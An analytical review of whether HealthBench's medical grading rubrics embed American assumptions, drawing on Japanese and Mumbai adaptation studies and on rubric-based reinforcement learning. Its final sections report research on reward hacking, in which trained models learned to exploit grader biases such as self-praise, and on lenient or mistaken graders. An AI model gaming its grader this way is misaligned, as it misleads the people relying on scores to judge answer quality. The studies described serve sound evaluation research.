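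OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grades with physicians' grades using macro-F1, which averages the grader's accuracy on criteria that a reply meets and on those it doesn't. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 out of 1, and *Does the Citation Matter?* obtained 0.707 in a partial repeat. Both checks covered only the 34 consensus criteria, so they don't show how well the grader handles a criterion about an American law or a drug sold under another name in Japan.

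### Who wrote the criteria

OpenAI's 262 physicians had practiced in 60 countries, but these figures don't show how many worked in the United States or whether they wrote for patients in their own countries. A doctor who trained in one country and now practices in another could count toward both. Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* names contributors at American institutions such as Mass General Brigham and Stanford. Because the list covers only doctors affiliated with health systems, it doesn't show what share of the 262 was American.

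HealthBench's criteria give little indication of where their standards come from. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that the criteria have no formal link to medical evidence or guidelines. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, warn that relying on expert opinion in this way risks building regional biases into the benchmark. If a criterion cited the 2025 American blood pressure guideline, a British reader could at least see why an answer that was correct under British guidelines had lost points.

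*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians, who had checked models' replies against the consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but which physician was judging explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments. A doctor's country could still make a difference. The physicians were anonymous, so the researchers could not compare countries, and the 2.4% reflects only a doctor's general tendency to be strict or lenient. If American doctors were stricter about blood pressure and British doctors about unnecessary scans, the two differences could cancel out.

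### Criteria for users in different countries

HealthBench groups its conversations into seven themes, two of which are directly relevant to the user's country. Global health, the largest theme with 1,098 conversations, tests whether a model can adapt its advice to places with different resources, customs and diseases, according to Ravichandran and colleagues. Context seeking, with 594 conversations, tests whether a model notices that important details are missing and asks for them. Each criterion also belongs to one of five skill categories, one of which, context awareness, covers regional constraints.

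Some of the content fits users outside the United States. The material adapted for *JHealthBench-L* included the American Heart Association's blood pressure stages, but also the number of an ambulance service called SAMU and a criterion about unnatural Portuguese. Hisada and colleagues mention criteria that call for an American or a Russian suicide hotline. Both hotlines are useless to a patient in Tokyo, but the Russian one is hardly evidence of an American default.

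However, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, found that 85.0% of the conversations were in English, 3.8% in Spanish and 3.5% in Portuguese. Another 29 languages made up the remaining 7.7%. Most of the conversations were synthetic. An English message could come from Lagos or London, so a physician writing criteria for it often had to assume a country, ignore location or reward a reply that covered several countries.

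Conflicts between treatment guidelines may affect only a small part of the total score. Liu and Liu found a named disease in 45.4% of the conversations, and hypertension appears only 68 times in the whole benchmark. American assumptions could matter more in questions about law, cost and where to get help.

### GPT-4.1 in Japanese

Hisada and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate all 5,000 conversations into Japanese and then answer them. GPT-4.1 also graded the Japanese replies against the original English criteria. The team took the English scores from OpenAI's published results.

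| Theme | Conversations | English | Japanese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,098 | 0.398 | 0.338 | −0.060 |
| Context seeking | 594 | 0.377 | 0.329 | −0.048 |
| Response depth | 360 | 0.473 | 0.437 | −0.036 |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | 0.575 | 0.544 | −0.031 |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | 0.661 | 0.637 | −0.024 |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,070 | 0.493 | 0.479 | −0.014 |
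| Health data tasks | 477 | 0.398 | 0.389 | −0.009 |
| All | 5,000 | 0.479 | 0.446 | −0.033 |

Global health makes up 22% of the conversations but accounts for about 40% of the overall drop. This fits the idea that criteria written for other countries penalized replies suited to Japan.

Translation probably created some of these mismatches. Suppose a user in Brazil asks a question in Portuguese, and the criterion rewards giving the Brazilian ambulance number. If the researchers translate the question into Japanese but keep the criterion, a model that gives Japan's number, 119, loses the points. The original criterion suited the Brazilian user and had no American bias.

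Hisada and colleagues think the grader applied the English criteria too literally to replies phrased in a Japanese way, which would be another explanation for the lower scores. The scores for each skill fit this explanation, since accuracy fell less (from 0.604 to 0.536) than following instructions (from 0.631 to 0.395) or communication quality (from 0.762 to 0.637).

In one example, a user newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asked what to eat. GPT-4.1 suggested lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). It failed a criterion whose examples of protein included tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. These examples are a poor fit for Japan, though tempeh is Indonesian and not especially American. The criterion also required a recommendation to eat more protein to feel full, which the reply lacked, so replacing the criterion's foods with Japanese ones would not have been enough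 to earn the points.

The overall drop is small enough for differences in method to matter. The team ran each test once and left negative scores as they were. Ravichandran and colleagues' version of the formula raises each reply's negative score to zero, while *JHealthBench-L* describes limiting only the final average to between 0 and 1. If OpenAI had raised individual replies' negative scores to zero, some of the drop would come from this difference in scoring.

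The choice of grader can matter even more. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.719 in Japanese and 0.511 in English on 30 HealthBench conversations. Medical experts graded the Japanese replies and GPT-5.5 graded the English ones, so the higher Japanese score does not show that the model gave better advice in Japanese.

### What the 39.1% figure counts

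Hisada and colleagues then asked how much of HealthBench would work in Japan. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, not a physician, to assign one of three labels to each conversation, taken together with its criteria.

| Label | Conversations | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable | 4,106 | 1,956 (39.1%) |
| Applicable with adjustments | 716 | 2,855 (57.1%) |
| Inapplicable | 133 | 189 (3.8%) |
| Total | 4,955 | 5,000 |

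The paper describes the right-hand column as a count of criteria, and concludes that more than 60% of them need changes or cannot be used in Japan. But the column adds up to 5,000, which is the number of conversations in HealthBench. The benchmark has 48,562 criteria. The model therefore appears to have given each rubric a single label, so a rubric with nine universal criteria and one that includes an American phone number would count as needing adjustment.

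The share of unsuitable criteria could therefore be anywhere from about 6%, if each of the 3,044 affected rubrics contained just one, to around 60%, if every criterion in those rubrics were unsuitable.

No Japanese clinician checked Gemini's labels. One rubric that Gemini labelled inapplicable concerns a user with psoriasis who cannot afford to return to the clinic. One of its criteria distinguishes short, unsupervised use of clobetasol, a very strong steroid, from longer use under supervision. Gemini's stated reason was that the drug is available only on prescription in Japan. But a doctor in another country might also worry about unsupervised use, so the problem may not be specific to Japan. Gemini could also easily have failed to flag a criterion that applied an American treatment threshold without naming its source.

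Even perfect labels would measure how well the conversations fit Japan, not whether they favor the United States. For example, Gemini put one conversation in the "adjustments" group because it involved cystic fibrosis, which is rare in Japan. The paper's example of an inapplicable case, a conversation about billing Medicare, is a clearer sign of American content.

### How a chatbot from Mumbai lost points

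Dey and colleagues examined the criteria more closely in their study of Myna Bolo, the reproductive-health chatbot for women in Mumbai. GPT-4 picked out 637 HealthBench conversations about reproductive health, and two reviewers confirmed the selection. The team used the 330 that had only a single message. Myna Bolo answered 244 of them and declined the other 86 because they needed specialist knowledge or referred to places it did not cover, such as Egypt or Germany.

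The automated grader gave the 244 answers consistently low scores, though the paper does not report an average. Local health workers had rated several of the same answers highly. The two reviewers, both native Hindi speakers who knew the local context, then looked for reasons and published seven examples.

| User's question | Myna Bolo's answer | Criterion it failed |
|---|---|---|
| What are the laws on breastfeeding in public? | India has no law against it, and a shawl can give privacy | Says it is allowed and protected, "at least in the US" |
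| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Rohu, katla, pomfret, salmon, sardines and some hilsa, all well cooked | Lists seven high-mercury fish to avoid, including shark and swordfish |
| What does an IUD (a contraceptive coil) cost? | Free in government hospitals, or 150–300 rupees from a pharmacy | Says insurance often covers it, and gives prices up to $1,300 without insurance |
| What does IVF cost? | 100,000–250,000 rupees per cycle | Gives estimates for America, the UK, Europe, Asia and Africa |
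| What can I take for depression two weeks after giving birth? | Herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and a doctor if the feelings last | Names prescription drugs such as sertraline or zuranolone |
| Is it normal for my period to be two weeks late? | Lists common causes and suggests a test "if there's a chance" of pregnancy | Recommends a test if the user is sexually active |
| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Treats 48 as the number of hours | Treats 48 as the user's age |

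The breastfeeding and IUD criteria are the clearest cases of American content. Neither question mentions the United States, but a reply earns points for describing American law or giving prices in dollars. Learning that an IUD might cost $1,300 in the United States doesn't help a woman in Mumbai who can have one fitted free at a government hospital.

The fish example is less clear. Dey and colleagues object that the list mostly contains fish sold in American markets, and a Mumbai version would need different names. But Myna Bolo recommended only safe fish and never named any that a pregnant woman should avoid. A rubric written in Mumbai could reasonably penalize that omission too.

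The depression example also combines two problems. Dey and colleagues argue that a chatbot should not suggest prescription drugs without a consultation, and Myna Bolo is designed not to. But the user had said she cried every day and couldn't sleep, and the chatbot told her that feeling this way was normal and that she should see a doctor if it didn't pass. A clinician in India might find that advice too relaxed, regardless of what the criterion says about sertraline.

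The last two examples have little to do with the United States. The late-period answer lost points for indirect wording, which the team defends because premarital sex is taboo for many of its users. The disagreement about "48" comes from an ambiguous message, which an American chatbot could also have read as hours.

Many other criteria required long explanations covering symptoms, treatment, prevention and helplines. Myna Bolo's answers are short by design, so it could lose many points even if the criteria had no American references. The reviewers chose their examples to illustrate problems and did not count how many of the 244 answers lost points for each reason. Their study shows that HealthBench contains American criteria, but not how common they are or how much they lowered the chatbot's scores.

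A low score for missing safety advice can be fair in any country. Hisada and colleagues also tested LLM-jp-3.1, an open Japanese model, which averaged −0.062 across all conversations. When a user with sickle cell anemia asked about painkillers, the model suggested acetaminophen and ibuprofen. It lost points for omitting doses and danger signs, such as chest pain or fever.

### When the question names no country

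In HealthBench's defense, some of Myna Bolo's answers may have been incomplete. The user who asked about breastfeeding laws did not say where she lived. A general chatbot that described only Indian law might mislead someone in another country, so a good reply could explain that the law varies, give a few examples and ask for the user's location. Myna Bolo can assume India because it serves women in Mumbai, but HealthBench's criteria were not written for a chatbot with a fixed location.

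This is a fair defense of criteria that reward breadth, such as the one on IVF. It does not justify the breastfeeding criterion, which a reply could meet by describing only American law but not by describing the law in India, Britain and Kenya. The IUD criterion has the same flaw.

A reply that covers five regions is longer, and most of it is irrelevant to any one user. Asking where the user lives would avoid this, but HealthBench grades only one reply per conversation. A model that only asked for the location could earn points for context seeking, but would lose those for facts it would have given in a later reply. The highest-scoring reply may therefore ask the question and also include American details in case a criterion requires them.

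Disagreements among the physicians support asking users for missing context, such as their country. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of physicians disagreeing about a reply, while genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. However, their category includes any missing detail, not only the country, and it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

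A better breastfeeding criterion would give points to a reply that either says the law varies and asks where the user lives, or names a country and states its law correctly. Both Myna Bolo and a careful general chatbot could then earn the points.

HealthBench's criteria are public, so researchers could search them for American laws, agencies, prices and phone numbers. They could then count how many of the matching criteria belong to conversations with no sign that the user is American. Clinicians would still need to identify drug choices and treatment thresholds that are American but not labeled that way.

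### A version for clinicians

OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional (2026), which tests only replies to clinicians, whereas HealthBench also covers replies to patients. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples come from doctors who deliberately looked for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. GPT-5.4 running in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while replies written by doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

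An American standard would suit the first users of ChatGPT for Clinicians. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that the free version is limited to verified clinicians in the United States, and that OpenAI plans pilots in other countries. But if criteria in HealthBench Professional assume American practice, a score of 59.0 would be weak evidence of how well the product follows the guidelines used in a hospital in Nairobi or Lyon.

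## What changed when HealthBench was adapted to Japan

*JHealthBench-L*, published in November 2026, gives better evidence of how many individual HealthBench criteria are unsuitable for Japan and how much those criteria distort a model's score. Gemini's labels could not show either, but for this study physicians reviewed the criteria one at a time. Researchers at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and the company Ubie adapted 79 HealthBench conversations, with 1,022 criteria, to Japanese health care. They then scored 18 models twice, once with the adapted rubrics and once with a plain translation of the originals.

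### How the team adapted the rubrics

GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and criteria into Japanese without changing their content, and the team kept this version as its baseline. GPT-5.5 also estimated how much each conversation would need to change. The team then selected 300 conversations with patients and other lay users, of which physicians worked on 80. Each went through four steps:

1. GPT-5.5 searched the web and drafted a Japanese version, citing government agencies, medical societies or the leaflets that come with drugs. It could replace a drug or rebuild a criterion that made no sense in Japan, but it could not change the points or add and delete criteria.

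2. One specialist compared each line of the draft with the plain translation, then accepted one of them, rewrote the line or deleted it. The specialist could also change the points.

3. Two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing whether a line came from the model or a colleague. They also graded one model's answer against the criteria.

4. A group centered on the physicians among the paper's authors settled the remaining disagreements.

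The group dropped one conversation, a request to translate English into French, because adapting it to Japan made no sense. The group planned for an hour of physicians' time per conversation, and the physicians received about 860,000 yen in total.

The table gives examples of what the team replaced.

| Original content | Japanese version |
|---|---|
| Ambulance numbers 191 and 192 | 119 |
| US helplines | The health ministry's *Mamorou yo Kokoro* service |
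| American Heart Association blood pressure stages | Japanese Society of Hypertension stages |
| An insurer's list of in-network providers | Screening through a municipality, employer or health insurer |
| Enoxaparin, an anti-clotting drug | Unfractionated heparin, an older one |
| "Unnatural in Portuguese" | "Unnatural in Japanese" |

Only some of these, such as the blood pressure stages, are conflicts between guidelines.

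Replacing a name is sometimes not enough, and the rest of the criterion has to change too. The team briefed its physicians with an Italian conversation about cough syrup. If GPT-5.5 had only swapped in the name of a Japanese product, an answer that correctly described that product's ingredients would have lost points.

### What the physicians still had to do

Specialists accepted GPT-5.5's draft for 80.7% of the 1,030 original criteria and the plain translation for 14.5%. They rewrote 45 criteria (4.4%) themselves and deleted five. The two reviewers then approved 93.6% of the criteria without asking for changes.

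These figures don't mean that GPT-5.5 could have done 95% of the work alone. The specialists edited with its draft in front of them, which may have influenced their choices, and in 140 cases the draft was identical to the translation. Physicians also made changes that GPT-5.5 was not allowed to make, such as removing duplicates or altering the points.

Reviewers found only five criteria that still contained foreign assumptions, but all five looked Japanese at first glance. In one type of error, the draft replaced a service that does not exist in Japan with the name of a Japanese institution, so checking only for foreign names would have missed it.

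### Two rubrics and nearly the same ranking

Each model answered every conversation three times, and an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, graded the answers. The average score rose from 0.424 under the translated rubrics to 0.451 under the localized ones. The five commercial models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, gained 0.066 on average, compared with 0.013 for the other 13. The translated rubrics had therefore understated the commercial models' lead.

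To compare the two rankings, the team used Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. Eighteen models make 153 pairs. According to the published scores, 139 pairs kept their order and 14 swapped, so:

tau = (139 − 14) ÷ 153 = 0.817

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means half the pairs have swapped order, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. *Benchmark^2* (2026) treats an average above 0.7 as high when it compares rankings from different samples of one benchmark. By that standard, localization changed the rankings only a little.

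However, a high tau is easier to reach with models that range from Claude Opus 5.5 to those with 8 billion parameters, because almost any sensible rubric would rank Opus above the 8-billion-parameter models. Most of the changes in rank were among models with similar scores. Qwen3-32B fell from 9th place to 14th although its score dropped by only 0.008.

Some of the 14 swaps may also be due to chance, because 79 conversations are too few to separate models with similar scores. The 95% confidence interval for tau in the Japanese study runs from 0.70 to 0.91. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found more than one model in the leading group on 12 of 14 public benchmarks.

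### Different verdicts on identical answers

For 44 of the 79 conversations, the team changed only the criteria, so it could grade the same answers under both rubrics and count how often a verdict flipped between "met" and "not met".

A language model can grade the same answer differently on a second reading, so some verdicts change even when the criterion doesn't. The team measured this noise on 183 criteria whose wording and points were the same in both versions, and the grader reversed 7.3% of its verdicts. On criteria with modified wording, it reversed 17.7%, so the rewriting accounts for roughly 10 percentage points. The rate was 10.7% for criteria that GPT-5.5 had only translated in different words and 25.5% for those it had rebuilt for Japan.

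Yet the average score on these 44 conversations rose by only 0.018, with a confidence interval that includes zero. *JHealthBench-L* attributes the small increase to extra credit and fewer false penalties partly canceling out. That can't be right as stated, because both raise scores. Any canceling must have come from other verdicts that changed in ways that lowered scores.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth 5 points each, and an answer meets six of them in the translated version. In the localized version, the answer gains credit for giving Japan's ambulance number but loses credit for recommending a drug that Japanese pharmacies don't sell. The score is 0.6 both times, although two of the ten verdicts have changed.

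A faulty criterion can be even harder to detect in a ranking than in an average. If it lowers every model's score by the same number of points, the ranking doesn't change.

### One answer about chest pain

One example is a conversation about sudden chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese. Claude Opus 5.5 advised the user to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive. It also mentioned #7119, which the Tokyo Fire Department runs in the capital for people unsure whether they need an ambulance. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the localized one, although only 4 of the 25 verdicts differed.

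One of the four, worth 9 points, concerned the emergency call. The translated criterion required the number 191, 192 or 193, so none of the 54 answers from the 18 models met it. Of the same 54 answers, 48 met it after the team changed the number to 119. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number.

The required numbers were Brazilian. The Australian government's travel service, Smartraveller, lists 192 for medical emergencies in Brazil and 193 for the fire service. The third number, 191, is questionable even in Brazil, since *Other Information*, a visitor page for the software conference Plone Conference, lists it as the federal highway police. The criterion penalized good Japanese advice because it required foreign numbers, not because of an American default.

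The translated rubric also penalized the answer for not suggesting aspirin. The American Heart Association says that first-aiders may encourage alert adults with chest pain to chew aspirin while they wait, unless they are allergic. The criterion resembles that advice, but the paper does not give its origin. Since the advice permits first-aiders to suggest aspirin but does not require it, it is a weak reason to deduct points.

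The models themselves, including those from American companies, mostly gave Japan's ambulance number when the user wrote in Japanese. This fits Wong's idea that a model can infer the right country from the user's language, at least for a fact this widely known.

### The criteria specific to Japan

Two language models each compared the old and new wording twice. In all four readings, they classed 335 criteria, a third of the total, as adapted to Japan, 231 as changed only in wording, 58 as generally improved and 240 as unchanged. The readings differed on the other 148. About 110 of these were classed as Japanese adaptations at least once, so the true share could be as high as 44%, still below the 60% of whole rubrics that Hisada and colleagues had flagged in 2025.

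The paper does not count how many of the 335 replaced something American, so the figure gives no estimate of American bias.

Localization reduced unfair deductions on these criteria. On the 44 unchanged conversations, the share of Japan-specific penalties that the answers triggered fell by 7.1 percentage points.

The paper calls Japan-specific criteria a main weakness of current models, but the weakness varies a great deal between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.679 on these criteria, close to its scores for accuracy (0.694) and completeness (0.639), the two categories that contain most of them. Qwen3-8B scored 0.211, well below its 0.347 for accuracy and 0.382 for completeness.

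The team also compared related models to see what might help. The table shows the change in the share of criteria met, in percentage points. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Models compared | Main difference | Japan-specific criteria | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Swallow-8B-SFT | Further training in Japanese | +17.4* | +11.2* |
| Qwen3-32B and Swallow-32B-SFT | Further training in Japanese | +6.4 | +1.6 |
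| LLM-jp-4 8B, instruct and thinking versions | Reasoning before answering | +13.6* | +19.4* |
| gpt-oss-120b and Weblab-MedLLM | Further training on medical data | +1.4 | +4.7* |
| LLM-jp-4 8B thinking and LLM-jp 4.1 8B | Newer version, shorter answers | −17.8* | −24.6* |

Training in Japanese most helped the small Qwen model, which had the most room to improve. Adding reinforcement learning to the Swallow models brought no significant gain at either size. The medical model was trained on synthetic data based on Japanese papers, textbooks, guidelines and exams, yet its scores on Japan-specific criteria barely improved. That result comes from comparing a single pair of models, which the team ran in different numerical formats.

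A higher score for local content may partly reflect longer answers. In the last row, the typical answer from LLM-jp 4.1 8B had 1,060 characters, compared with 4,434 from the older thinking model. A short answer can miss many criteria by leaving things out, as happened with Myna Bolo.

### Faults that had nothing to do with Japan

Over a third of the problems that the team corrected during quality control were already in HealthBench, according to the paper's discussion. The appendix puts the share at roughly a third of 67 items that reviewers flagged. Several of the examples would mislead a grader in any country:

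- One criterion deducted 8 points for telling a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions. The team changed this to 8 points in the answer's favor.

- A rubric about postnatal depression deducted 10 points for changing the timing of an antidepressant without advising the patient to consult her psychiatrist. It also awarded 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses, so the same advice could trigger both.

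- A criterion worth 10 points rewarded an answer that "incorrectly" said a herbal mix could not definitely cure migraines, although the statement is correct.

- Another ended in mid-sentence, with "Uses heavily technical terms like."

The translated rubrics kept all these faults, so part of the difference between the two sets of scores comes from repairing HealthBench. A similar review for American patients should have found the same errors. Because the localized rubrics correct them, the localized scores are not comparable with HealthBench's original English scores either.

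### How far the results reach

The 17.7% flip rate comes from conversations the team chose because they seemed to need work, so it does not apply to HealthBench as a whole. GPT-5.5 had marked 270 of the 300 candidates as needing minor or major edits, and the specialists covered only a few fields, including cardiology, neurology and obstetrics. A random sample would probably contain fewer criteria that needed changing.

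The sample also excludes questions from clinicians. Patients need emergency numbers, insurance advice and the names of over-the-counter drugs, all of which differ between countries. Clinicians' questions are more likely to depend on treatment guidelines, so the results are weak evidence of how often guideline-based criteria conflict with Japanese practice.

The two physicians who judged whether answers met the localized criteria agreed in 75.6% of cases. They would have agreed about half the time by chance, since about half the answers met their criteria. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.51, usually considered moderate.

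The automated grader agreed with the final, adjudicated verdicts more closely than the two physicians had agreed with each other. But physicians graded answers only against the localized criteria, so nobody checked the grader on the translated criteria that the team later modified. Each comparison in the 17.7% figure uses one of those translated criteria. A second grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, produced nearly the same average change in score on nine of the models, so the overall shift is less likely to be an artifact of one grader.

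### Judging a rubric by its leaderboard

With a tau of 0.817, translation is good enough for some purposes. A developer who used the translated rubrics to choose among the 18 models would still have ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first and Claude Opus 5.5 second.

The choice between two models with closer scores could depend on which rubrics were used. Weblab-MedLLM scored higher than GPT-6.1-Sol under the translated rubrics (0.517 to 0.497) but lower under the localized ones (0.510 to 0.574). Benchmark errors can make the top systems hard to rank in other fields too. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the items in a test of turning questions into database queries are faulty, and finds that the leading system cannot be reliably distinguished from the next 20.

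A stable ranking also doesn't show that the rubric is correct. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) calls correlation with an observed leaderboard "a sensitivity diagnostic, not a ground-truth accuracy measure". Two rubrics can rank the same model first even if both reward bad advice, or if one marks down every model for giving the right phone number.

A hospital that wants to know whether a particular answer is safe for its patients needs the individual verdicts more than the ranking. Checking them requires local physicians, a fixed set of answers and a repeat grading to measure noise. In the chest-pain case, a physician who saw 54 failures out of 54 on a basic safety criterion would have checked the criterion before blaming the models.

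## Whether rubric training strengthens or weakens the American default

Rubric training makes a model's highest-scoring answers more likely, so it could strengthen or weaken the American default, depending on the criteria, the prompts and the grader. Several teams have trained models on HealthBench or similar rubrics, but none appears to have tested which country's guidelines the model followed afterwards.

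### From sampled answers to an update

Most of these teams compare the sampled answers using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, describe how they applied it to HealthBench at the Chinese company Ant Group:

1. The model writes four answers to one question.

2. The grader decides whether each answer meets each criterion.

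3. A program turns the points into a reward by dividing them by the positive points available, as HealthBench does, and setting negative results to zero.

4. The program compares each reward with the average for the four answers, which gives the answer's "advantage".

5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A cap limits how far a single update can move the model.

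The formula for the fourth step is:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Dividing by it puts easy and hard questions on a similar scale.

Ye and colleagues used 32 questions per update, with about 11 criteria each, and every update required some 1,400 verdicts. When a separate model did the grading, it took 70–80% of the time for each update. This gives developers a reason to choose small, fast graders, which make more mistakes.

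### One blood pressure question under three rubrics

The following example is invented. A user writes, "My blood pressure was 134/84 at the clinic. Is that high?" and names no country. The model samples four answers:

- The American answer calls the reading stage 1 hypertension.

- The European answer calls it elevated blood pressure and says that hypertension starts at 140/90.

- The two-country answer gives both categories and says which applies in the United States and which in Europe.

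- The location question asks where the user lives, because the threshold differs between countries.

All three rubrics give 2 points for suggesting repeat measurements at home and 2 for advising less salt and more exercise. The first three answers do both. The location question is shorter, and suggests measuring again but gives no lifestyle advice. The rubrics differ only in a criterion worth 6 points:

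- The fixed rubric requires the answer to call the reading stage 1 hypertension.

- The conditional rubric requires the category used in the user's country. If the user names no country, the answer must give the categories for at least two and label them.

- The location rubric requires the answer to ask which country the user is in.

The table gives each answer's reward, with its advantage in brackets.

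| Sampled answer | Fixed rubric | Conditional rubric | Location rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| American answer | 1.0 (+0.98) | 0.4 (−0.33) | 0.4 (−0.58) |
| European answer | 0.4 (−0.70) | 0.4 (−0.33) | 0.4 (−0.58) |
| Two-country answer | 1.0 (+0.98) | 1.0 (+1.67) | 0.4 (−0.58) |
| Location question | 0.2 (−1.26) | 0.2 (−1.00) | 0.8 (+1.73) |
| Group average | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training with the fixed rubric makes the American answer more likely and the European one less likely. It also favors the two-country answer, which mentions stage 1 hypertension and so meets the criterion. A rubric that contains an American fact can therefore reinforce answers that cover several countries, if the model samples them often, as well as purely American ones.

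The conditional rubric makes only the two-country answer more likely. It discourages asking for the user's location even more than it discourages giving the American answer, although asking is sensible when the country is unknown. A physician could fix this by changing the rubric to accept either a labelled pair of categories or a question about the country.

The location rubric makes the model more likely to ask the location question only because that criterion is worth more than the lifestyle advice the short reply leaves out. If the criterion were worth 3 points instead of 6, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the smaller gap. At 2 points, all four answers would tie and the model would learn nothing from the group. At 1 point, the reply that asks the question would score lowest and become less likely, even though the rubric awards a point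 for asking.

### Conditions that would strengthen or weaken the default

In the example, training strengthens the default when the criterion requires an American fact and the user has named no country. HealthBench contains such criteria, including one on breastfeeding law that Dey and colleagues found. If the user had said they were in Madrid, a physician would probably have written a European criterion. The risk is greatest when the prompt gives the physician no reason to think about the country.

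The training prompts also limit what a model can learn from a conditional rubric. If a prompt says the user lives in Madrid, the European answer scores 1.0 under this rubric and the American one 0.4, so training rewards the model for using the location. If no prompt indicates a country, the model may learn to list several thresholds without learning which to choose for a patient in Spain.

The model must also produce the local answer at least occasionally, because training can only reinforce answers the model samples. Suppose a model gives the American answer nine times in ten to a question from a British patient. In 66% of groups of four sampled answers, and 43% of groups of eight, every answer would be American, so the guideline criterion could not favor one over another. A model that doesn't know the British recommendation might never produce it. Training would then need to start with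 examples of the British answer or include the guideline in the prompt.

Even a well-written rubric can reward the American default if the grader misapplies it. Suppose the criterion for the user in Madrid requires "the correct category for the user's country", but the grader uses 130/80 as the threshold for hypertension everywhere. It would accept the American answer and reject the European one, so the conditional rubric would have the same effect as the fixed one. Stating the Spanish threshold in the criterion makes this mistake less likely.

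Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found a grading error involving location. A HealthBench user asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, a tube that keeps an artery open, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient was. The model only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader awarded the points anyway.

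In the invented example, the same mistake would credit the two-country answer with asking for the user's location, raising its reward under the location rubric from 0.4 to 1.0. Its advantage would rise from −0.58 to +1.35, while the location question's would fall from +1.73 to +0.58. The model would learn more strongly to mention that countries differ than to ask where the user is.

To measure how common such errors are, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the points in 82.0% of the cases it had originally credited, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. To address this, Fan and Yoon score separately whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, then use the lowest of the three scores. They also let a model clarify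 vague criteria during training, so "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location".

Training can also give a model its grader's preferences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a particular feature unrelated to its quality. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HealthBench with one such bias at a time.

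| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
| Bonus for praising its own answer | 36.1 |

The model learned to exploit these three biases but not a fourth, a bonus for a particular format. In both of Wang and colleagues' datasets, models tended to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature already appeared in good answers early in training. An American threshold could be such a feature, since a model with an American default already includes it in many otherwise good answers. None of the four biases concerned a country, but the same method could test a bias toward one country's guidelines by adding a bonus for American thresholds.

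In Ye and colleagues' best run, the model graded its own answers. This takes fewer resources than using a separate grader, but a model that treats the American threshold as universal when answering would probably do the same when grading. Self-grading can also be lenient. Before training, Qwen3-32B gave its own answers to HealthBench's hardest questions an average score of 0.288, while GPT-4.1 scored the same answers at 0.147.

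### Published training on medical rubrics

HealthBench has no separate training set, so researchers divide its 5,000 conversations themselves. Ye and colleagues trained on 4,000 and tested on the 1,000 that make up HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult questions. Lan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon used a random split of the same size in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026). *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead describes training on the medical part of RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics, and testing on HealthBench.

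| Study | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | HealthBench Hard | 0.147 before training, 0.446 after, 0.500 with self-grading |
| Lan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 1,000 random conversations | 0.762 with ordinary rubric training, 0.788 with their method |
| Fan and Yoon | Qwen3-4B | Accuracy on HealthBench Hard | 8.8% before, 10.6% with ordinary rubric training, 13.0% with their method |
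| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-4B | HealthBench | 26.6% before, 32.1% after |

The scores are not comparable between rows, because the teams used different graders and test questions. Within a row, they show that rubric training can raise a model's score substantially. Ye and colleagues' self-graded model scored above the 0.462 they list for GPT-5. Fine-tuning the model to imitate HealthBench's example answers lowered its score instead, almost to zero on the hard questions.

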